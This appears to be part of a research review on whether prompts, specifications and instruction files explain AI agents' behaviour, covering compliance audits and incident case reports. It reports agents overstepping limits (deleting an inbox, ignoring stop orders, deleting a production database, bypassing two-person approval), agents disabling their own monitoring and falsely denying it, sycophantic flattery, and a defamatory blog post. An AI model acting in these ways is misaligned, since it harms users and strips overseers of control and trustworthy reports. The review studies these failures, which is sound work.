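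With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the auditor caught 1.4% of the harmful cases by only questioning the models, 23.1% by only reading the data and 56.2% with every tool. The last figure depends on allowing a single false alarm, because each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models. With none allowed, the auditor caught 6.2% with every tool and 45.3% with a smaller set. The results suggest that a model is much less opaque when its training records are available. But records have limits, and *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026), from Anthropic, found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

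### Missing, interacting and mixed causes

An investigator cannot use deletion to test the effect of an instruction that was never in the prompt. If the shop's prompt does not define approval, the investigator has to write a clause that does, add it and rerun the case. A drop in refunds shows that the new clause would have prevented the mistake, but many other clauses might have done the same, and deciding which of them the document should have contained is partly a matter of judgement. If compaction removed an existing rule, the answer is much clearer, because the investigator knows which text to restore. Missing training examples are harder to investigate than missing instructions, because an absent example has no influence to estimate and testing a candidate requires a training run.

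Clauses can also mask each other's effects. Suppose that the ambiguous sentence and a $500 limit in the refund tool's description are each enough to make the agent pay. If either one is deleted, the agent still pays, so testing one clause at a time detects no effect from either. Shapley values would attribute the payment equally to both, but calculating them requires reruns with different combinations removed. Forty sentences form 780 pairs, so testing each pair 20 times takes 15,600 reruns, which is a lot but possible. Testing all of the roughly one trillion combinations is not feasible, so investigators have to sample them or rely on a good guess about which clauses affect the same decision. Training examples interact in the same way, but there are far more of them and each test requires a training run.

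The hardest cases to settle are those in which the document and the training act together. Suppose that the shop's agent also has a detachable add-on, trained on conversations that reward quick resolutions. The shop replays the refund with and without each, again with invented numbers:

| | With the ambiguous sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| With the add-on | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Without the add-on | 3 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

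Testing only the prompt shows that removing the sentence prevents 16 of the 18 refunds, and testing only the add-on shows that removing it prevents 15. Both results are sound. They add up to more than 18 because most of the refunds depend on both causes, so they are counted twice. The Shapley calculation assigns 9 refunds to the sentence and 8 to the add-on, but this is a convention for sharing credit. The shop does not need it to fix the fault, since removing either cause almost eliminates the refunds, and rewording the sentence is quicker than changing the add-on.

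The division matters more when different people are responsible for the two causes, for example if a contractor trained the add-on and wants to blame the shop's wording. It also matters more if the same training would make the agent mishandle the next ambiguous sentence. The shop can fill in the whole table only because it can detach the add-on. If the tendency came from the provider's own training, the shop could fill in only the top row, and its replays would always identify the sentence as the cause.

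## Audits that compare real documents with real behaviour

Most of the experiments described so far used documents, tasks or models that researchers had built for the purpose. An audit compares a document already in use with what the system did. This is more realistic, but auditors can seldom rerun the system without the document, so they learn more about whether the system followed the document than about what caused its behaviour.

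### Checking commits against instruction files

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, audited the instruction files that coding agents read at run time. They collected 621 versions of such files and 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that agents had made in 268 public repositories. The agents were GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. Checking every rule by hand would have taken far too long, so the researchers turned the rules into test scripts:

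1. A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the files. Of these, 6,552 were explicit, asked for a concrete action and would leave a trace in the project's files. "Run the linter" fails the last condition, because nothing in the finished code shows whether the agent ran it.
2. For each of these rules, the model described what compliance would look like. If a rule requires method names in camelCase, every method name that a commit adds or changes has to match that pattern.
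3. A second model wrote ten scripts to check for this. It also invented ten pairs of commits, each with one that obeyed the rule and one that broke it.
4. The researchers ran every script on every pair. They accepted a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and at least one of the other scripts largely agreed with it. This produced scripts for 4,123 rules.
5. They ran each script on the commits that agents had made under that version of the file, leaving out commits that touched no file of the relevant type. Only 2,053 rules had a commit to check.

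For each rule, the researchers calculated the share of relevant commits that complied. The average was 59.8%, but few rules were close to that. Agents apparently followed 1,116 rules (54.4%) in every relevant commit, 766 (37.3%) in none, and the other 171 in only some. The table shows the categories with at least 30 rules.

| What the rules concern | Rules checked | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|
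| Building and running the project | 62 | 69.9% |
| Build settings | 48 | 67.5% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Code quality | 37 | 63.5% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% |
| Development process, such as commit messages | 50 | 34.0% |

When the researchers left out rules with few relevant commits, only the gap between implementation details and testing remained statistically significant. Among the agents, Copilot averaged 66.0%, Claude Code 52.2% and Codex 51.2%. Copilot's lead over Claude Code also remained significant without those rules, but the files written for each agent contain different mixes of rules, so Copilot may have had easier ones.

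Small samples partly explain the split between rules that were always followed and rules that were never followed. The 540 rules with just one relevant commit could only score 0% or 100%. But among rules with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% still scored 0% or 100%.

Faulty scripts are a more serious problem. One of the researchers checked 94 accepted scripts by hand and found that 27 did not test what the rule required. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the file, such as a particular filename, as a requirement. Such a script would reject nearly every commit, so agents would seem never to follow the rule. If the same share of the 2,053 scripts is faulty, about 590 rules have a faulty script, not far below the 766 that agents supposedly never followed. Leaving out rules with few commits does not solve this, because a faulty script can produce the same wrong result every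 time.

Other errors make agents look more compliant than they are. Of the accepted scripts, 62.3% report compliance when they find nothing relevant to check, and filtering by file type can't remove every such case. Voria and colleagues could not work out the net effect of the two kinds of error. The audit is good evidence that compliance is uneven, but the exact percentages are much less certain.

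The audit also reveals little about the rules that matter most for control. Only 18 security rules remained after all five steps, and for many limits on a coding agent's conduct, the code doesn't show whether the agent followed them. A rule such as the shop's refund limit would be easier to audit because the log of tool calls records every refund.

### Why compliance does not prove that the file worked

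Suppose an instruction file tells agents to name Python functions in snake_case. Agents would probably do so anyway, since this is the usual Python style and the surrounding code uses it. If agents use snake_case 90% of the time when the file includes the rule and 88% when it doesn't, the rule raises compliance by only two percentage points.

Voria and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure compliance without the rule. They argue that compliance with project-specific rules has fewer alternative explanations, which is reasonable for an unusual rule in a new project but less convincing when the agent can copy the convention from neighbouring files. The scripts also examine whole files after each commit, so code that a person wrote earlier can count for or against the agent.

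Gloaguen and colleagues compared agents with and without instruction files and found that agents used the package manager uv far more often when a file mentioned it. An auditor could do the same with real commits by restoring a sample of repositories to their earlier state and running the agent with and without each rule.

A violation is also ambiguous, because the user may have asked for something that overrode the file, or the rule may have been out of date. An agent that followed an outdated rule, as Xu and Wu's agents usually did, would count as compliant in this audit.

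### What instruction files contain and how they age

Instruction files mostly describe how a project works. Voria and colleagues cite a survey of 2,300 files by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, in which 69.9% covered implementation details, 67.7% architecture, 62.3% build and run commands, and only 14.5% security. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found that only 31 of 6,145 configuration files declared explicit permissions. Many files also read more like documentation than orders, and nearly a third of the statements that Voria and colleagues extracted were not explicit instructions.

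These files are the most common way to configure a coding agent. In Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues' *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026), 70% to 98% of the repositories that configured a given agent had such a file, while 13% to 22% had skills, which are reusable guides to particular tasks.

People seem to revise these files rarely, though how rarely is uncertain. Xu and Wu write that companies never changed 73.8% of AI configuration files after adding them, based on 441 repositories. The figure comes from *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers private repositories from 27 companies. Only 217 of the 441 repositories contained any such file, and the analysis of changes over time covered 196 repositories between January 2025 and February 2026. A file added in January 2026 therefore had only weeks in which to change.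 The figure also includes tool settings and agent definitions as well as instruction files.

Other samples give lower figures. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues, 2025) and *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) cover only AGENTS.md files.

| Study | Files | Never changed after the first commit |
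|---|---|---|
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | Configuration files in company repositories | 73.8% |
| *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* | 6,145 configuration files | 58.5% |
| Mohsenimofidi and colleagues | 155 AGENTS.md files | 50% |
| dos Santos and colleagues | About 100 AGENTS.md files | 24% |

These revision rates are low partly because many of the files were new. In the sample of 6,145 files, two thirds were less than six months old. People did update the files in this sample, but about half as often as the files that control GitHub's automated workflows (0.4 and 0.75 commits a month). The 24 unchanged files that dos Santos and colleagues found, however, were all in projects where work had continued.

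An unchanged file may still be correct, so a better measure of ageing is whether the text matches the code. Xu and Wu cite a study in which Treude and Baltes ran an automatic checker on 356 public repositories. In 23.0% of them, the checker flagged instruction files for referring to code that no longer existed. It can only detect missing names, so it would miss an instruction to use print() after the team has moved to logging.

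Even well-maintained projects have this problem for short periods. In 2026, the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages, but a skill file for agents listed version 18 for another 13 days. For 24 days, an AGENTS.md file in Codex CLI's own repository included an instruction to update a document that had already been deleted.

It is unclear whether such files improve the code. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also studied open-source projects that had adopted coding agents as their first AI tool. Cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, rose by 53% in projects without committed AI configuration and by 27% in projects with it. On the analysis's logarithmic scale, the estimates are 0.42 and 0.24, with standard errors of 0.12 and 0.08. If the estimates are independent, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.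 The projects with configuration were also more popular, and better-run projects may be more likely to have such files.

### Checking models against published specifications

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) audited models against documents that their developers had published. Their main test checks whether three things from the same developer agree: a specification, a model's answers to prompts, and a model's judgements of those answers. If OpenAI's model answers a prompt and the same model then judges that the answer breaks OpenAI's rule, at least one of the three is at fault. Ahmed and colleagues call this agreement *three-way consistency* and regard it as the minimum a developer should achieve.

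The audit split each specification into statements and used GPT-4.1 to generate prompts that tested compliance with each one. It kept 20 prompts per statement, 2,360 in all. The judge received the statement with examples of good and bad answers, then rated whether the model had complied.

| Developer | Document | Statements | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude's constitution, 2023 version | 49 | 0.816 |
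| OpenAI | Model Spec, 2025 version | 46 | 0.759 |
| Google | Rules for Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot | 23 | 0.64 |

Google's score is the lowest and the hardest to interpret, because it is unclear whether the Sparrow rules still apply to Google's models. The ranking of OpenAI and Anthropic is also uncertain, because the program searched for revealing prompts by trying them on GPT-4.1, so the final set may be harder for OpenAI's models. Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts to produce a mixture of good and bad answers, so a score of 0.759 does not mean the model breaks its specification in a quarter of ordinary conversations.

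A model that judges its own answers may overlook its mistakes. To check this, Ahmed and colleagues had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google judge the answers of all 16 models in the study. The averages were close to the three-way scores, so favouritism is a less likely explanation, though all three judges could still share the same misreading.

Most models scored badly on a statement in the Model Spec about preventing imminent harm. The statement tells the model to give a disclaimer and generic advice, and the judges failed models that explained how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording, since CPR might prevent the harm. People found this faulty clause by reading the document, but it explained the judges' verdicts rather than the models' behaviour.

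The study also offers a rough test of whether training on a specification causes models to comply with it. Anthropic's models complied with OpenAI's specification more often overall than OpenAI's own models did, although Anthropic presumably did not train them on it. Other developers therefore want much of the same behaviour that a specification asks for. The exception was OpenAI's rule that refusals be short and free of preaching, which GPT models followed much better than the others. Compliance with a distinctive rule like that is better evidence that a developer's own training had an effect.

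OpenAI later published its own audit. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested six models on 596 short conversations that covered 225 clauses. In one conversation, a developer tells the model to reply with a single haiku whatever happens. When a user asks for three, the model complies only if it writes one.

Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. With 596 prompts, each score has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the gap between the last two models may be due to chance. GPT-5 Thinking also did the grading, which may have helped it rank first. Guo and Wolfe point out that the Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older models, so some of their failures involve rules that did not exist at the time of training.

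The audit covers everyday conversations and leaves out agents, images and adversarial prompts. Each prompt came with a short note telling the grader what compliance meant in that case. These notes made the grading more accurate, although in theory the Spec should have been enough. If OpenAI's own grader needs help applying the Spec, an outside reader is likely to need it too.

### Contradictions and ambiguities

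In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for cases that a specification fails to settle. They took pairs of values from a list of more than 3,000 and generated over 300,000 requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user who is about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely save 50%. The researchers then measured how much the answers from twelve models differed in the values they favoured.

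They then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, using three models from different companies as judges. All five failed together on 1.1% of a random sample of these requests, and on 5.1% of the requests where they disagreed strongly with one another. If five very different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer could satisfy them, and the researchers did find principles in the Spec that contradict each other. The models may also share a fault from similar training, so a joint failure is a reason to examine the text but does not by itself show that it is wrong.

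In 17.9% of the cases with strong disagreement, all five models passed. The Spec allowed all of their substantially different answers, so a user could not have known from reading it which one to expect.

The judges often disagreed about what the Spec meant, so a compliance score depends partly on which judge assigns it. Each pair of judges gave the same verdict about 70% of the time, and their agreement after correcting for chance was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect.

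OpenAI has since revised the Spec several times, and all these audits predate the edition of 29 October 2026. That edition has more examples, but Mowshowitz objects that many of them have obvious answers and do not show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) similarly criticised the constitution that Anthropic replaced in January 2026 for leaving the model to balance competing principles without specifying what it should do when they conflicted.

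### What outsiders can read

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish specifications. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan wrote that no other developer had done so. This may be out of date, since Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) write in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers "from around the world" have begun to publish them.

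Fewer developers are known to publish system prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, praises Anthropic for publishing both its prompts and its specification. xAI also publishes prompts, and started doing so after an incident. The index gives Anthropic a B+ for sharing information and gives DeepSeek and Mistral a D-, but only two of the ten indicators behind each grade concern prompts and specifications.

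Developers usually withhold the material that would connect a specification with behaviour. Chan notes that details of how developers generate training data may be too commercially sensitive to release, and that a list of what they monitor could help attackers. Anthropic promises to report where Claude's behaviour departs from its intentions, for example in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Such reports are uncommon for agents. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a survey of 30 agents in which only four had a system card of their own. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30.

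AI companies vary widely in overall openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave IBM 95 points and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. A company can score well overall without releasing the prompt behind a particular product.

Even when a developer publishes a prompt, outsiders generally have to trust that the product uses it. Chan suggests hardware-signed attestation, in which the processor running the model would sign a record of what it had loaded, and anyone could check that record against the published prompt. Chan says developers could commit to this in future, but warns that it might slow the system down. The signed record would show which text the model received, but not whether the model followed it.

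Governments request some of this information, mostly for their own use. According to Chan, a US executive order requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and open about ideological judgements. Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal procurement, lists information that agencies can request from sellers, such as steps they have taken that affect factual accuracy. Neither document covers the rest of a model's behaviour.

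Chan reports that Measure 7.1 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign the code to submit their specifications to the EU's AI Office, which does not make them public. The developers may also have to document how well their models follow the parts of the specifications that concern systemic risks, such as harmful manipulation. They probably would not have to do this for a rule that the model should obey the law.

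Chan also sees a risk in demanding evidence of adherence, because developers could improve their results by making rules vaguer or leaving out the difficult ones. Most of these measures concern the companies that build models. The customer with the faulty coffee grinder might be able to read the specification of the model behind the shop's agent, but the $100 limit is in the shop's own prompt, which the shop has no evident duty to disclose.

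## Case reports from deployed systems

Unlike an audit, which checks many rules against many actions, a case report follows one failure from the first complaint to the fix. It can therefore show whether people who urgently needed to find the cause did so, and whether a readable document helped them. The table compares five cases.

| Case | What people could read | Cause named | What changed, and when | Still unknown |
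|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | Nothing outside xAI | xAI: an unauthorised edit to the prompt | The behaviour stopped within hours | The added text and its author |
| Grok, July 2025 | A published prompt without the added lines | xAI: three lines added by a software update | xAI disabled the bot after 16 hours, then deleted the lines | The size of each line's effect |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | The Model Spec, which discourages flattery | OpenAI: several training changes combined | A new prompt after two days, then the old weights | How much each change contributed |
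| Deleted email, February 2026 | The user's instruction and part of the chat | The user: compaction removed the instruction | The user ended the program by hand | What the summary contained |
| Attack on a maintainer, February 2026 | An instruction file from an anonymous operator | None established | The agent apologised, but ran for six days after the attack | Which model acted, and who wrote the file's key lines |

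### Grok's prompt in May and July 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok replies in public to people who tag it on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), this lasted a few hours. xAI then announced that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning. In the company's words, which IT-Online quotes, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

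xAI did not publish the added text or say who wrote it. Some of Grok's replies included what purported to be the instruction, but a model's description of its own prompt is weak evidence. Outsiders therefore have little besides the company's word. The explanation is plausible all the same, because the behaviour was narrow, began suddenly and ended within hours, which fits an edit to a prompt much better than a training run.

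The case also illustrates a drawback of instructions that are easy to change. One person altered what Grok told everyone on X, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that they bypassed xAI's review process. Achieving the same effect through training would presumably have been harder to do unnoticed. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, add checks on edits and set up a team to monitor Grok around the clock. It had already blamed an unauthorised change for a similar controversy that February.

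On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update to the software around the model added a set of old instructions to Grok's context at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Staff noticed the bad replies the next morning, and xAI disabled the bot that afternoon.

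To find the cause, the team ran "multiple ablations and experiments", in a passage that Willison (2025) also quotes. An ablation removes part of a system to see what changes. The team blamed three of the 11 added lines:

- one that told Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct"
- one that told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering
- one that told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

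xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to match the extremist posts it was answering instead of refusing. It deleted all the added instructions and tested the bot on simulations of the threads that had set it off.

This is the best real example of what advocates of specification documents promise. People found, tested and removed particular lines, and xAI published its explanation within four days. But xAI gave no figures, so nobody outside the company can tell how many replays it ran, how large each line's effect was, or whether the lines were harmful only in combination.

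The line about offending people, which xAI blamed, did not appear anywhere in the history of its published prompts, as Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. Readers of those prompts could reasonably have suspected either of two other new lines. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI changed the published prompt over the 4 July weekend, and that one new line told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, described users objecting to another new instruction, to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. xAI was updating the published prompts by hand, and Willison recommended that it publish each new one automatically.

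Automatic publication would help only if it covered the whole context. The added lines came from the harness, so even an up-to-date copy of the main prompt could have omitted them. Chan proposed a signed record of what the model actually received, which would have included them.

The published line may also have contributed, because it and one of the added lines both encouraged Grok to be politically incorrect, and two such lines can reinforce each other. xAI did not report testing the added lines without the published one.

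xAI said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. That is right about where the text came from, but it doesn't settle why the text had such an effect. Two of the three lines are ordinary style advice of a kind that a shop might give its own agent. A model with different weights might have matched the tone of an angry post without praising Hitler. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had earlier given an explanation closer to this, that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". Deleting the lines was still the quickest fix, but it left open how the same model would respond to the next badly chosen piece of style advice.

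### Flattery in GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Here the company traced the fault to training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence:

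- On Thursday 24 April, the release began. It was complete on Friday.
- By Sunday, early usage and users' feedback had made the problem clear.
- Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it says reduced much of the harm.
- On Monday, it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which people sometimes use to reward agreement. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

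OpenAI called this an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Properly separating the effects of even three changes would take six more training runs, because there are eight possible combinations and OpenAI already had two of them, the old model and the new one. OpenAI does not report having done these runs.

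OpenAI could fix the fault without knowing its cause because it had kept the old weights. Once the company decided to roll back the update, doing so took about a day, so removing a trained fault was not especially slow. Noticing the fault took longer. Before the release, automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. Grok's July posts were public and shocking, which made that fault easier to notice, so its faster fix is weak evidence that prompts are easier to repair than weights.

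Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec already had an entire section against sycophancy when the model became sycophantic. The Spec made it easy to agree that the model had misbehaved, but it did not help to find the reward that had caused the behaviour.

Comparing the prompts could even have misled an investigator. Fortune also reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted GPT-4o's system prompts from before and after the rollback and found changes that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had rewritten the prompt on Sunday night as a remedy, so the two texts would have differed even if the old wording had not contributed to the flattery. It may have contributed, though, since OpenAI does not report how the updated model behaved under different prompts.

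xAI used a similar stopgap a few days after the MechaHitler posts. When people asked its new model, Grok 4, "What do you think?", the model sometimes searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject and aligned its answer with that. According to the company's statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own but that it was xAI's model. xAI changed the prompt to discourage this. The Decoder (2025) reports that a note in the new prompt added that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". An auditor who read that prompt would have found a clause against the behaviour and would have had to look elsewhere for its source.

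### An instruction lost from an inbox

OpenClaw is a harness that people can run on their own computers to give a language model access to their email and other accounts. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, connected it to her inbox and told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting messages without asking.

According to Yue, quoted by Willison (2026), her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction in the process. The agent had apparently lost the limit on its task but evidently still had the task, since one of its commands carried the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15".

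This explanation is credible because compaction often removed the same kind of rule in Chen's experiments. Yue has published her instruction and a screenshot of the conversation, but the summary that replaced the earlier context is missing. If the summary omits the instruction, an investigator could restore the instruction, connect a dummy inbox and rerun the session to see whether the deletions stop.

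Compaction does not explain everything that went wrong. Within three minutes, Yue sent the agent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on until she ran to her computer and stopped the program there. She sent those messages after the deletions had begun, so a summary made beforehand could not have dropped them. The harness may have held them back until the agent finished what it was doing, or the model may have received them and continued. A log of the context at each step would show which happened. This matters because the first fault needs a change to the harness, while the second may need a different model.

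Yue had tested the agent for weeks. Goldman (2026) reports that it had worked well on a smaller test inbox, and that Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". If the small inbox never triggered compaction, testing on it could not have revealed this fault. A shop that tests its refund agent only on short conversations has the same problem.

Accounts differ even on the damage. Goldman writes that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, a later research paper says it deleted more than 200 emails, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete them. 3DTested reports that the agent edited its MEMORY.md file afterwards as a correction, and that the file's contents survive compaction. The edit could therefore preserve an instruction to wait next time, but it would not make the agent respond to an order to stop.

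### The agent that attacked a maintainer

The second OpenClaw case comes closer to testing whether an instruction file can explain an agent's action. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice. The post was about 1,100 words long.

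The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and supplied its SOUL.md, the file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reprints the file with Shambaugh's analysis. The file opens by calling the agent a "scientific programming God". Its "core truths" include instructions to have strong opinions, call things out, champion free speech and not stand down ("Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you"). Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", the file instructs the agent not to be an asshole or leak private information, and adds that "Everything else is fair game".

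Shambaugh finds it easy to see how an agent with these instructions would write such a post. The tone fits, but the post also seems to break the file's only real rule, so a person who read the file beforehand could have predicted either an attack or restraint. Shambaugh was struck by how unremarkable the file is. It contains no instruction to harm anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safety training.

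Instructions outside SOUL.md may have mattered as much. The operator had told the agent to blog frequently about its work and to document its dealings on GitHub, the site that hosts Matplotlib's code. When the agent reported comments on its proposals, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". So the agent already had somewhere to publish and a habit of replying without approval.

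It is also unclear who wrote the file. OpenClaw's standard version invites the agent to edit it, and this one ended with "This file is yours to evolve." The operator did not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech were added or changed. The file also told the agent to inform the user of any edit, so either the agent broke that rule, the operator missed or forgot the message, or the operator wrote the lines. A saved history of the file would show when the lines appeared. Without that history, letting an agent rewrite its own instructions removes much of the benefit of having them in writing.

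Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. His evidence for the first possibility includes how quickly long posts appeared and the agent's 59 hours of continuous activity. These are one person's estimates, and he notes that the operator's whole account could be invented.

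A replay could test the file's influence. An experimenter would recreate the rejected proposal and run the agent many times with OpenClaw's standard SOUL.md, with MJ Rathbun's, and with MJ Rathbun's without the combative lines. Choosing a model would be difficult because the operator switched between models from several providers, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports. An attack like this may also be rare under any file. If it happens once in 500 rejections, the experimenter would need about 1,500 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The combative lines could make an attack ten times as likely even if nearly every agent that reads them still behaves well.

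The file makes the post less surprising but does not establish why the agent wrote it. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator's only guidance was equally loose: "you should act more professional". The agent published an apology but left the attack online, and the operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh then asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account has since been inactive.

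### Permission that nobody gave

Agents sometimes interpret an instruction as giving them permission that its writer never intended. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports two cases that OpenAI disclosed on 20 October 2026. In both, agents at the company took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agent was merely too determined to finish its task, but also said that it had no satisfying explanation.

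These cases suggest that a bad action does not always trace back to a bad clause. OpenAI could not explain what its agents did, even with access to the instructions, the logs and the weights. Adding a sentence saying that routine instructions never authorise changes to monitoring might well work, but it would be a patch for a tendency in the model, as the late-night change to GPT-4o's prompt was, and no specification could list everything that a routine instruction does not authorise. OpenAI also could not have relied on the agent's own account, since the agent's denial was false. A developer therefore needs to keep a record of changes to monitoring where the agent cannot alter it.

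Nine days later OpenAI published the revised Model Spec, in which a user's explicit instruction can override the section on side effects. This is sensible when a user wants a drastic change, but it relies more on the model's ability to tell explicit permission from a routine request, which is the ability that failed in the two monitoring cases. The dates alone don't show that the cases influenced the revision.

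### Two collections of cases

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classified 695 publicly reported incidents from 2016 to 2026, drawn from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. It found that 261 of them (37.6%) involved a "boundary violation", in which an agent did more, or reached further, than the user understood they had delegated. Because the sample includes only reported failures, the 37.6% does not measure how often agents exceed their instructions in ordinary use.

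It also covers many systems that are not agents in the sense used so far. Of the 261 boundary violations, 170 occurred at low autonomy, where a person was involved in each contribution the system made. In one, an image generator lightened an Asian student's skin and gave her blue eyes when she asked for a more professional headshot. The other 91 occurred at high autonomy. In one of these, OpenAI's Operator bought a dozen eggs for about $31 when a journalist had only asked it to find cheap ones.

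The proportion is almost the same at low autonomy (170 of 453 incidents) and high autonomy (91 of 242). Both figures depend on what people chose to report, so they don't show that autonomy makes no difference, and Wang and colleagues decline to draw any inference from such comparisons. They also checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests that the search missed about 230 in total.

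The categories describe what went wrong between people and the system, and an incident can fall into several of them. They do not separate faulty instructions from faulty training. That would be hard to do anyway, because neither database records how many actions an agent took after the last human input or whether anyone had to approve the harmful action.

Some of the incidents bear on what a written rule can achieve. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database after he had ordered a freeze on all changes. His instruction had no obvious fault to correct. Wang and colleagues argue that a ban in a prompt is "a request the agent weighs against others" and cannot act as a barrier.

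Software barriers can also fail. Amazon required two people to approve changes to its live systems, but its Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the requirement and took a service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. A refund tool that requires a manager's approval code would fail in the same way if the shop's agent had the manager's login.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected users' reports of milder failures. They gathered 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to find accounts of agents handling a delegated task in ways the user did not expect. The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. The most frequent type was an agent that kept running without making progress.

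| Type of failure | Share of the 6,623 reports |
|---|---|
| Running on without progress | 15.4% |
| Ignoring an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departing from the agreed or expected course | 11.5% |
| Reporting actions it had not taken | 10.3% |
| Acting outside the scope of the task | 7.5% |
| Taking a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Getting round a security control | 1.3% |

Over the 18 months, the share of reports about ignored instructions and abandoned plans fell from 31% to 21%. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions. This is possible, but complaints about wasted time and computing also became more common, which could have lowered the share even if models had not improved.

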